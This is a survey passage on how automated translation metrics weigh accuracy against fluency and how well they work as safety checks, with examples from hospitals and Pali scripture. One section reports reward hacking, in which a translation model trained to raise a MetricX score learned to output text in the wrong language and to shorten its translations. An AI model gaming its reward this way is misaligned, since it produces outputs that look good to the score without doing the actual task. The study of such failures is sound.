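This alone doesn't rule out a flat curve, which would mean no tradeoff. Flamich and colleagues therefore add the premise that the standard for natural English should be the same whatever language a text comes from. The output of a perfectly accurate system depends on its sources, so it would match ordinary English only by coincidence. For example, an English translation that preserved everything Japanese honorifics convey about the speakers' relationship would need paraphrases that sound unnatural.

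They also tried to trace the curve in practice. Gemini 1.5 Flash produced 1,024 candidate translations for each sentence in an English–German test set, and they selected the best candidate under many weightings of accuracy and naturalness. The results formed a curve of the predicted shape, as choosing the best weighted sum guarantees. More usefully, they found that the best candidate changed with the weighting, so the most accurate translation was often not the most natural.

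Weaker systems can improve in both respects at once, so accuracy and fluency rise together among them. Among systems near the limit, the relationship reverses. Lim and colleagues explain a similar reversal between a whole corpus and a single sentence with Bayes' rule. For a source *x* and a translation *y*,

*p*(*y* | *x*) ∝ *p*(*x* | *y*) × *p*(*y*).

Here *p*(*x* | *y*), the probability of the source given the translation, represents accuracy, and *p*(*y*), the probability of the translation on its own, represents fluency. Good translations of one sentence all have a high *p*(*y* | *x*), so the product of accuracy and fluency is roughly constant, and if one is higher, the other must be lower. The product can vary between sentences, and a difficult sentence may get translations that are both inaccurate and disfluent. Pooling easy and difficult sentences can therefore produce a positive correlation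 between accuracy and fluency.

Probabilities from a translation model followed this pattern in three corpora. The pooled correlations were between 0.63 and 0.69, but most correlations within sentences were negative. Text length probably inflates the pooled correlations, because longer texts have lower probabilities on both measures.

The strength of this tradeoff for a given sentence was essentially uncorrelated with its strength in the human ratings of that sentence, so the formula only weakly explains the human scores. Labelling may account for part of the human tradeoff, because each marked error counts as either accuracy or fluency. If annotators label the same flaw differently in two translations, one translation loses accuracy points and the other loses fluency points.

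The tradeoff means that any single score must weigh accuracy against fluency, but it doesn't explain why accuracy gets more weight. It also doesn't apply to wrong numbers, since correcting "ten tablets" to "two tablets" doesn't reduce fluency.

### How researchers choose the best evaluator

The choice of translation systems in a comparison can unintentionally determine how much accuracy counts relative to fluency. In the five WMT sets that Shayegh and colleagues studied, the variance between systems averaged 0.36 for accuracy penalties and 0.12 for fluency penalties, so the human ranking depends mostly on accuracy. Three invented systems show the effect.

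| System | Accuracy penalty | Fluency penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 5 |

An evaluator that measures only accuracy ranks all three pairs of systems correctly. One that measures only fluency ranks B above A, so it gets only two pairs right. The accuracy evaluator does better because these systems differ more in accuracy than in fluency, even though each penalty point counts equally.

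This can affect a metric during training as well as in the final comparison. Juraska and colleagues saved successive versions of MetricX-24 and kept the one that agreed best with WMT's human ratings. Agreement on individual translations made up three quarters of the criterion, and agreement on whole systems the rest. Any lean in the test data can therefore influence which version users get. Developers could test this by choosing among the same saved versions with a more balanced set of systems and checking whether the chosen version leans less. BLEU and chrF have fixed formulas, so such selection can't have caused their lean.

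Accuracy penalties could vary more because MQM assigns more points to accuracy errors or because WMT happened to include systems that differed mainly in accuracy. To isolate the effect of the systems, Shayegh and colleagues used

*F* = variation between systems ÷ variation within systems.

Doubling every accuracy penalty would multiply both the numerator and the denominator of *F* by four, leaving *F* unchanged. The average *F* was 38.5 for accuracy and 7.7 for fluency, so the choice of systems contributed to the imbalance.

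They then built artificial systems to balance the comparison. The first took the most accurate available translation of every sentence, the next took the second most accurate, and so on. They built another set the same way for fluency. With both sets together, *F* was 93.6 for accuracy and 72.4 for fluency.

In this balanced comparison of 13 metrics, CometKiwi-22 XXL fell from first to seventh, while a version of MetricX that the researchers had trained rose from seventh to third. The metric trained only on accuracy penalties rose from fourth to first. The original choice of systems clearly affected the rankings, but measuring accuracy well was still an advantage after the systems were balanced.

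Shayegh and Kazemi criticise the artificial systems as unrepresentative. Real systems translate some sentences well and others badly, while an artificial system built from the best translation of every sentence is consistently good. Scores within each artificial system therefore vary too little, which distorts estimates of how certain a ranking is.

They keep the real systems and give them different weights instead. Their parameter β measures the balance:

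β = accuracy variance ÷ (accuracy variance + fluency variance).

With equal weights, the three invented systems have a β of 0.80. Giving A a weight of 0.2 and B and C weights of 0.4 each lowers β to 0.74. Each pair of systems counts in proportion to the product of their weights, so the pair B and C now makes up half of the comparison. The evaluator that measures only fluency now scores 75% instead of 67%. Many sets of weights can produce the same β, and the method chooses the most even one so that a few systems don't dominate.

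Reweighting can't create differences between systems that don't already exist. In the example, β can't fall below 0.50, the value for B and C alone. Some real data sets, such as Japanese–Chinese from 2024, allow only a narrow range of β.

To check the method, Shayegh and Kazemi took real evaluators from 11 data sets and shifted their scores towards accuracy or fluency by known amounts. As β rose, the comparison consistently favoured the versions that leaned further towards accuracy. Reweighting generally distorted the comparison less than the artificial systems did.

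How much β affects the ranking of existing metrics depends on the data. The ranking of several MetricX and xCOMET versions changed with β for Chinese–English in 2023 but stayed largely stable for English–German in 2024. The researchers chose these two sets to illustrate both outcomes, so they don't show how common either is. Rankings also changed with the choice of systems when β was fixed, so the balance between accuracy and fluency is only one source of instability.

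The same β can produce different preferences in different data sets, so Shayegh and Kazemi suggest writing a few pairs of translations, one slightly more accurate and the other slightly more fluent. Users choose the translation they prefer in each pair, then adjust β until the comparison favours evaluators that agree with them. A hospital and a publisher could therefore choose different values of β for the same data.

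### Attempts to repair the sensitivity

Behnke and colleagues tried four ways to make their quality-estimation model use the source. The table gives correlations with human ratings. A low correlation when the model sees only the translation means it can no longer predict the ratings well without the source.

| Training method | English–German, both texts | Translation alone | English–Chinese, both texts | Translation alone |
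|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Add Romanian–English data | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Also learn to spot mismatched texts | 0.42 | −0.08 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Discourage predictions from the translation alone | 0.21 | −0.09 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Give less weight to examples that need no source | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

Training the model to spot mismatched texts as an extra task gave the best balance. Half of the examples for this task paired a source with the translation of another sentence, so the model had to read both. These mismatches worked better than subtler examples in which a language model changed the meaning but usually kept the grammar correct. The method raised the correlation from 0.38 to 0.56 on Romanian–English, which the English–German model had not seen in training. These results show that the model uses the source more, but they don't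 measure how much it deducts for a fluent mistranslation.

SEScore is trained to account for severity without human ratings. Its developers insert, delete, replace or swap words in correct sentences, adding up to five errors to each. After each change, a second model estimates the probability that the old sentence implies the new one, and the probability that the new one implies the old. If both are at least 0.9, the error counts as minor and subtracts 1 point. Otherwise it counts as severe and subtracts 5. SEScore learns to predict each sentence's total.

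The table averages the published correlations with human scores over English–German and Chinese–English tests from 2020 and 2021.

| Version | Individual translations (Kendall) | Whole systems (Pearson) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of averaged vectors, no training on errors | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Artificial errors, all counted as minor | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Artificial errors graded by severity | 0.20 | 0.63 |

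Training on errors nearly doubled agreement with human judgments of individual translations, which suggests that similarity alone doesn't capture much of what people notice. Grading the errors by severity added little to that agreement but greatly improved the ranking of whole systems.

The grading rule itself favours accuracy, because it counts an error as severe only if the error changes the meaning. A badly scrambled sentence that is still understandable should therefore count as minor. The rule may also be too strict about small changes in meaning. Drinking from a glass doesn't imply drinking from a cup, so "cup" in the tablet instruction could be penalised as heavily as a wrong dose. Xu and colleagues also found that SEScore has difficulty detecting punctuation errors, and they did not publish a comparison of its deductions for minor and severe errors.

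The improvements in MetricX-24 are larger but barely show up in the usual comparisons. When Juraska and colleagues added only the artificial examples, agreement with human rankings of individual translations went from 61.2% to 61.8% for English–German and from 54.6% to 54.4% for Chinese–English. Each figure comes from a single training run, so such small changes may be chance. WMT's ordinary test sets contain few of these failures, so a developer who looked only at agreement would have had little reason to keep the examples.

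MetricX-25, the successor to MetricX-24, keeps a small share of the same artificial examples. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) replaced the underlying language model with Gemma 3 and added the names of the source and target languages to the input. The names were meant to help the metric accept text left in the source language when that is appropriate, for instance between two dialects. They might also help it penalise output in the wrong language, a weakness of MetricX-24.

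MetricX-25 matched human rankings of individual translations better than its predecessor did, with agreement rising from 53.2% to 55.5% for English–German and from 53.9% to 57.7% for Japanese–Chinese. Results for whole systems were mixed. The developers did not report results by kind of error or train a version without the artificial examples, so it isn't clear whether the new metric detects omissions, unrelated sentences or the wrong language any better than the old one.

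## Can such a score serve as a safety or quality check?

An automated score is a weak safety check for a single translation, mainly because there is no error-free version to compare it with, as there is in a minimal-pair test. A hospital about to release a leaflet has only one score, and a low score may mean an error or just an unusual text. Automated scores are more useful for deciding which translations people should read first and for ranking whole systems.

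### What a threshold lets through

Suppose an evaluator's scores for sound translations follow a bell curve, because some texts are longer, harder or more oddly worded than others. A hospital sets a threshold that rejects the lowest 10% of sound translations, which puts it 1.28 standard deviations below their average. If an error lowers the score by *d* standard deviations, the share of damaged translations that still pass is

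pass rate = Φ(1.28 − *d*),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*.

| Drop caused by the error (standard deviations) | Damaged translations that pass | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 0.64 |
| 1 | 61% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 24% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 4% | 0.98 |

The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen damaged translation scores lower than a randomly chosen sound one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Under these assumptions the AUC equals Φ(*d* / √2), so we can use a published AUC to roughly estimate the drop *d*.

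The false additions in *DEMETR*, which lowered COMET's score by an average of 0.41 standard deviations, would pass the hospital's threshold about 81% of the time. To stop 90% of the errors that lower the score by half a standard deviation, the hospital would need a stricter threshold that also rejects 78% of its sound translations.

The check helps even less when serious errors are rare. If 30 of 1,000 translations contain an error that lowers the score by half a standard deviation, the original threshold rejects six or seven of them, along with 97 sound translations. Among the translations the hospital releases, the share with a serious error falls only from 3.0% to 2.6%.

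Averages over many texts can hide serious errors even if the evaluator follows MQM perfectly. Suppose two systems each translate 1,000 dosage instructions. One leaves out 60 plural endings and gets 60 penalty points. The other makes no minor errors but turns ten maximum doses into minimum doses and gets 50 points, so it has the better average.

Average human ratings can be just as uninformative about harm. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, translators rated each tool's translations of four instructions into three languages. ChatGPT-4 averaged 3.79, Microsoft Copilot 3.60 and Google Translate 3.50. The translators found five potentially harmful errors in the output of Copilot and Google Translate, and none in ChatGPT-4's. Twelve translations per tool are too few to rank the tools by safety, but a reader could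 not have told from the averages alone which tools had made these errors.

### Critical errors as a yes-or-no question

Critical error detection replaces the score with a decision on whether a translation is safe to use. Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2025), in *SynCED-EnDe 2025*, built an English–German dataset for this task from recent posts on the question-and-answer site StackExchange and guidance on the British government's website. DeepL translated the sentences, and GPT-4o inserted one error into half of the translations. There are five kinds of error, in equal numbers:

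- a wrong or missing name
- a wrong number, unit or date
- a reversed negation or sentiment
- a changed or missing safety instruction
- an insult or profanity that is not in the source

Language models rechecked all the labels three times. People then verified the 1,000 test pairs, but not the 8,000 training pairs.

Chopra and colleagues trained XLM-R, a multilingual language model, to recognise the damaged translations. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect decisions, was 0.82 in one account of the results and 0.84 in another. Judging by the scores published with the lower figure, the model caught about 408 of the 500 damaged translations and wrongly flagged about five of the 500 sound ones.

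XLM-R did much worse on natural errors, with an MCC of 0.46 on a 2021 WMT dataset of translated Wikipedia comments. By the same calculation, which is less exact here, it probably missed 36% to 47% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% to 16% of the sound translations. If 30 of 1,000 translations had critical errors, it would catch 16 to 19 of them and raise 100 to 160 false alarms. At its rates for inserted errors, it would catch 24 or 25 and raise about ten false alarms.

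Chopra and colleagues credit the improvement to balanced labels and better annotation. The balance of the test set can't explain much of it, because with the same decision rates on the Wikipedia comments, the detector's MCC would be below 0.5 on a balanced set too. Balanced training data and cleaner labels may well have helped. But GPT-4o generated both the training and test errors with the same prompt, so the detector may partly have learned how GPT-4o introduces errors. The result for natural errors is therefore a safer guide to how the detector would perform in practice.

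### Choosing what people should review

A score can also rank translations so that reviewers with limited time start with the riskiest. Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, tested this on 15,493 passages in Pali, the classical language of Theravada Buddhist scripture. Three language models translated every passage into English.

Three stronger models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then scored a sample of 3,000 translations from 0 to 100 without a reference translation. A second panel used models in the same class as the translators, and no model scored its own work. The table shows how many of the major errors were in the translations with the lowest average scores.

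| Share of translations reviewed | Major errors found, stronger judges | Major errors found, similar judges |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59% | 44% |
| 10% | 82% | 61% |
| 20% | 95% | 79% |

These figures probably overstate the stronger judges' performance, because the same three models also decided which translations contained major errors, although they could see a human translation when they did. As a check, Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, labelled 500 translations by hand. Against these labels, the stronger judges' AUC fell from 0.970 to 0.924, which corresponds to translations with major errors scoring about 2 standard deviations lower instead of 2.7. The similar judges' AUC fell from 0.885 to 0.789.

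Measured against the hand-made labels, the worst-scoring 10% of translations contained 47% of the major errors. The highest possible share was 55%, because the set had 91 major errors and 10% of its 500 translations is only 50. The worst-scoring 20% could have contained all 91, and the judges' scores placed 74% of them there. Metzger had deliberately filled this set with difficult cases, so the rate on ordinary translations may be higher.

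Some serious errors would remain after such a review. Metzger estimates that about 1,360 of the 46,479 translations (2.9%) contain a major error. If reviewers read the worst-scoring 20%, the two sets of labels suggest that between 70 and 360 of these flawed translations would go unread. The method also needs a judge better than the translator, which a user who already translates with the strongest available model can't get.

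Distance from human translations is a cruder way to choose. *From Outliers to Errors* (Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso, 2026) compared Pali machine translations with three published human versions. It measured each machine translation's distance from the centre of the human versions, relative to their own distance from that centre. Among translations at 1.5 to 2 times the human distance, only 7.9% had major errors and about 80% were valid variations. Beyond three times the human distance, 51.6% had major errors. Rejecting every translation beyond 1.5 times the human distance would therefore have discarded many good translations because they differed from the human versions.

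### Evidence from medicine

A serious error in prescription directions can have little effect on a score. *PharmMT* (2022) describes two machine outputs that each differed from the reference by one word or symbol. One was correct and the other contained a serious dosage error, but BLEU and METEOR, another metric that compares a translation with a reference, scored them similarly.

A low score sometimes reflects a real translation error. *Benchmarking AI-Powered Translation of the EQ-5D-5L Patient-Reported Outcome Measure Using Automated Metrics* reports that Google translated the health questionnaire heading "Self-care", which refers to washing and dressing, into French words that suggest medical treatment. COMET scored the heading 0.398, compared with about 0.98 for simple sentences that matched the reference exactly. BLEU gave it 0, but BLEU would also give 0 to a correct heading that used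 different words from the reference.

Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues (2026), in *Fluent but not fail-safe*, tested whether scores could pick out the radiology reports that need review. DeepL translated 310 German reports into English, and radiologists rated and corrected the translations. Their ratings were good or excellent 65% of the time. But DeepL had translated "Mehrsklerosierung", which means increased hardening, as "multiple sclerosis", a disease of the nervous system.

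All eight radiologists read 30 of the reports, and a report counted as needing review if any of them rated it poor or unusable. BLEU, chrF++, BERTScore, COMET-QE and two language-model judges (Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.1) identified these reports with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.65. Even the highest AUC corresponds to flawed reports scoring only about half a standard deviation lower than the others. With a difference that small, the hospital's threshold would let through more than three quarters of the flawed reports.

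However, the radiologists' ratings were unreliable. Their agreement was 0.078 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so one low rating may reflect a strict reader more than a bad translation. An evaluator can't predict ratings that are mostly noise. Thirty reports are too few to show that these evaluators are useless, but the results give a hospital no reason to rely on them.

Seibold and colleagues had more success with a model that predicted which short passages radiologists would correct. Trained on corrections to the other 280 reports, it reached an AUC of 0.731 for passages that at least six of the eight readers had changed. The two results aren't directly comparable because the tasks differ, but a marked passage is more useful to a busy reviewer than a score for the whole report.

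A
 score is useful as a check if it helps someone make a better decision. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, asked 65 physicians who knew no Chinese whether they would give patients Chinese translations of 28 sentences from emergency discharge instructions. One group saw a quality label derived from a COMET-QE score, and the other saw a back-translation of the Chinese into English by Google Translate.

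The label showed physicians whether the translation kept all, most or only some of the meaning. The middle label covered a band of just 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, so a tiny change in score could change the label. Bilingual physicians had judged nine of the translations to carry at least a moderate clinical risk. Based on their COMET-QE scores, two of these got the best label, five the middle one and two the worst.

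The labels still improved decisions overall. Mehandru and colleagues counted each decision as right or wrong and weighted it by the physician's confidence. This measure rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with the labels, but only from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translation. Back-translation worked better for the dangerous sentences. When a translation garbled an instruction to start two antibiotics, 94% of the back-translation group withheld the translation, compared with 53% of the group that saw labels.

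Some of that success may come from general suspicion, because the back-translation group was worse at recognising good translations. A back-translation can look wrong even when the Chinese is right. In an emergency department, though, the delay that usually results from withholding a good translation is less serious than the injury a wrong one can cause.

### When the score becomes the target

Developers also use scores to select translations and to train systems. Faults that the score doesn't penalise then do more harm, because selection and training both favour them. *RIVAL* (2025) calls this reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its reward signal instead of getting better at the actual task.

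Simply picking the translations that metrics rank highest can let serious errors through. In *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) needed substitute references for WMT's 2026 comparison. They generated up to 26 machine translations of each of 3,277 documents and kept the one that MetricX-24 and CometKiwi ranked best. A language-identification program labelled 154 of the selected translations as being in the wrong language. Nine of these were correct Indonesian that the program had mistaken for Malay, but the other 145 were real failures. For 51 of the 198 documents meant to be translated into Kazakh, the selected translation was in Russian.

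Training on the score makes the problem much worse. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, trained LLaMAX, a language model that translates between about 100 languages, to raise its MetricX-24 score. The model wrote eight translations of each sentence, MetricX scored them without a reference translation, and training made the better-scoring ones more likely. The share of its translations in the wrong language rose from 8% before training to 92% afterwards.

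They repaired the reward with two additional checks:

reward = −25 if the translation is in the wrong language,

reward = MetricX score + 20 × word alignment otherwise.

The MetricX score here runs from −25 to 0, so a translation in the wrong language always gets the worst possible result. Word alignment measures how many words in the source and the translation have a counterpart in the other text, so it falls if the translation omits or adds something.

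| | Before training | MetricX only | With language check | With both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong language | 8% | 92% | 4% | 4% |
| Average length (reference: 62) | 83 | 40 | 79 | 65 |
| Word overlap with reference | 15.7 | 1.5 | 12.4 | 18.1 |

The language check fixed the most obvious failure but left the translations more than a quarter longer than the references. A second neural metric, xCOMET, would not have revealed this. It scored the padded translations slightly higher than those of the fully repaired system (70.8 against 70.3), even though the padded ones overlapped much less with the references. In two language pairs, human annotators preferred the fully repaired system to the original model in 42% and 51% of cases, and the original in 24% and 10%.

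Training on a language-model judge's scores can also harm a translation model, though the harm was far milder in *North Small Translate*, where Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) trained a model for 50 languages this way. Accuracy improved, but the model got worse in a few languages with little training data, which they attribute to the judge's weakness in those languages. Average quality fell from 80.1% to 80.0%, and a short final round of training on the problem cases raised it to 81.8%. These figures also come from a language-model judge, so they may not reflect errors that such judges miss.

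### An uneven score can still rank systems

A score with these weaknesses can still compare systems well. Suppose one system consistently translates better than another, but an evaluator with random errors scores its translation higher on only 57% of segments. Averaged over 100 independent segments, the better system's score will still be higher about 96% of the time. In Kanojia and colleagues' study, three metrics agreed with human preferences between individual translations in only 56% to 58% of cases. But after they added a language check, the references they selected with these metrics produced a ranking of 30 systems that matched human judgments as well as the ranking from human references did, with rank correlations of 0.83 and 0.82 respectively.

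Errors that affect all systems alike also tend to cancel out in a ranking. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) studied language-model tests that DeepL had translated from English. Translation errors lowered the models' accuracy by about 6 to 8 percentage points, but removing the estimated effect mainly shifted the absolute scores and hardly changed the models' ranking.

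However, averaging doesn't remove a systematic preference. GPT-5.5 produced 23% of the references that Kanojia and colleagues chose. It ranked first when they scored systems by overlap with those references, but eighth in the human evaluation. Even a reliable ranking doesn't show whether the best system is safe. A hospital could sensibly use scores to choose between two systems and then find that the better one still reverses the meaning of one dosing instruction in a hundred.

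### Remedies and what they cost

Separate scores for accuracy and fluency let users apply their own standards. In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025), translators rated the two separately for instructions from a children's hospital in Seattle. The machine's Spanish was less fluent than the professionals' but about as accurate, and both had clinically important errors in 7% of sections. A single score would not have shown that the machine's shortfall was mainly in style.

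A separate accuracy score still doesn't measure harm. The machine's Chinese translations averaged higher for accuracy than its Vietnamese ones (4.23 out of 5 against 3.82), but 52% of the Chinese sections contained clinically important errors, compared with 41% of the Vietnamese sections. Different translators rated each language, which may explain part of this mismatch. Separate scores take little extra work to produce if the evaluator already lists errors by type, but users then have to set and test two thresholds.

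A veto rule blocks a translation for a single critical error, however good the rest is. Metzger tried a version that flagged a Pali translation if any of the three stronger judges scored it 60 or lower. It flagged 4.5% of the sample, and 80% of the flagged translations had major errors. But it found only 53% of all major errors, so a translation that passes isn't necessarily safe.

The veto also depends on which evaluator marks the errors. Kanojia and colleagues found that xCOMET marked 6.77 errors per paragraph where human annotators marked 0.72, and that it often labeled minor errors major or critical. It could also pass fluent text in the wrong language with no errors marked. They therefore used critical errors only to choose between translations with nearly equal scores. GPT-5.2 is a better candidate. Thellmann and colleagues found that its marks on translated test questions matched those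 of professionals with an F1 score of 0.55, compared with 0.28 for xCOMET. But judges sometimes grade a serious error as minor, and the veto then fails.

A separate program can check for only one kind of error. The evidence for this approach is strongest for language identification. When Kanojia and colleagues subtracted a penalty for the wrong language, the number of winning translations labelled as being in the wrong language fell from 154 to zero, and the average MetricX score was still better than with their original method. However, the penalty also lowered the scores of correct Indonesian translations.

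Numbers are also easy to compare. A program can convert "zwei" and "two" to the same digit and flag a translation that has "ten". This would make up for COMET's weakness on numbers, and it doesn't depend on how many points a metric deducts. But it would also flag a correct conversion from miles to kilometres, and it would miss a translation that has "no fewer than two" instead of "no more than two". A check for negation wouldn't reliably catch that error either, since both phrases contain "no".

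Checks for numbers, names and negation also catch only some of the dangerous errors. In the radiology reports, the recurring problems were with abbreviations, terminology, anatomy and diagnoses, and negation errors were less common. A radiology department would benefit more from a list of its own abbreviations with approved translations than from these checks.

Before adopting an evaluator, an organisation can take 100 good translations of its own texts, insert the errors it fears most, and count how many damaged versions pass its intended threshold. Someone who reads both languages has to confirm each pair. Even if none of the 100 passes, the true pass rate could still be as high as 3%. Inserted errors can also be easier to detect than natural ones, so the test is more reliable for ruling out a bad evaluator than for approving a good one.

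Testing on one's own texts matters because thresholds don't transfer well. Mehandru and colleagues set theirs using 125 sentences from simulated conversations between doctors and patients, and the resulting labels were too favorable when applied to discharge instructions. Testing also helped Google's developers, who used artificial failures to find and repair weaknesses in MetricX.

Human review is the most reliable remedy, and sometimes the law requires it. Martos and colleagues note that Section 1557 of the US Affordable Care Act prohibits machine translation of medical documents without human review "when accuracy is essential". But human review is slow and expensive. Professional translations commonly take several days, which is too long for a patient about to leave an emergency department. At the prices in *Beyond Prompts*, having a linguist review only the riskiest tenth of 10,000 segments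 would cost about $4,900 instead of almost $49,000, so even an imperfect ranking by risk is valuable.

Human translations need checking too, since Martos and colleagues report clinically important errors in 7% of the professionals' Spanish sections and 20% of their Chinese ones. Reviewers, including the radiologists, also agree poorly when they rate a whole text. Seibold and colleagues found much closer agreement between the radiologists' corrected versions, with an average BLEU score of 83 between any two. That figure is inflated because the versions came from the same draft and shared every word that nobody changed. Still, several radiologists often corrected the same mistake, and unlike a rating, a correction makes the text safer for the next reader.
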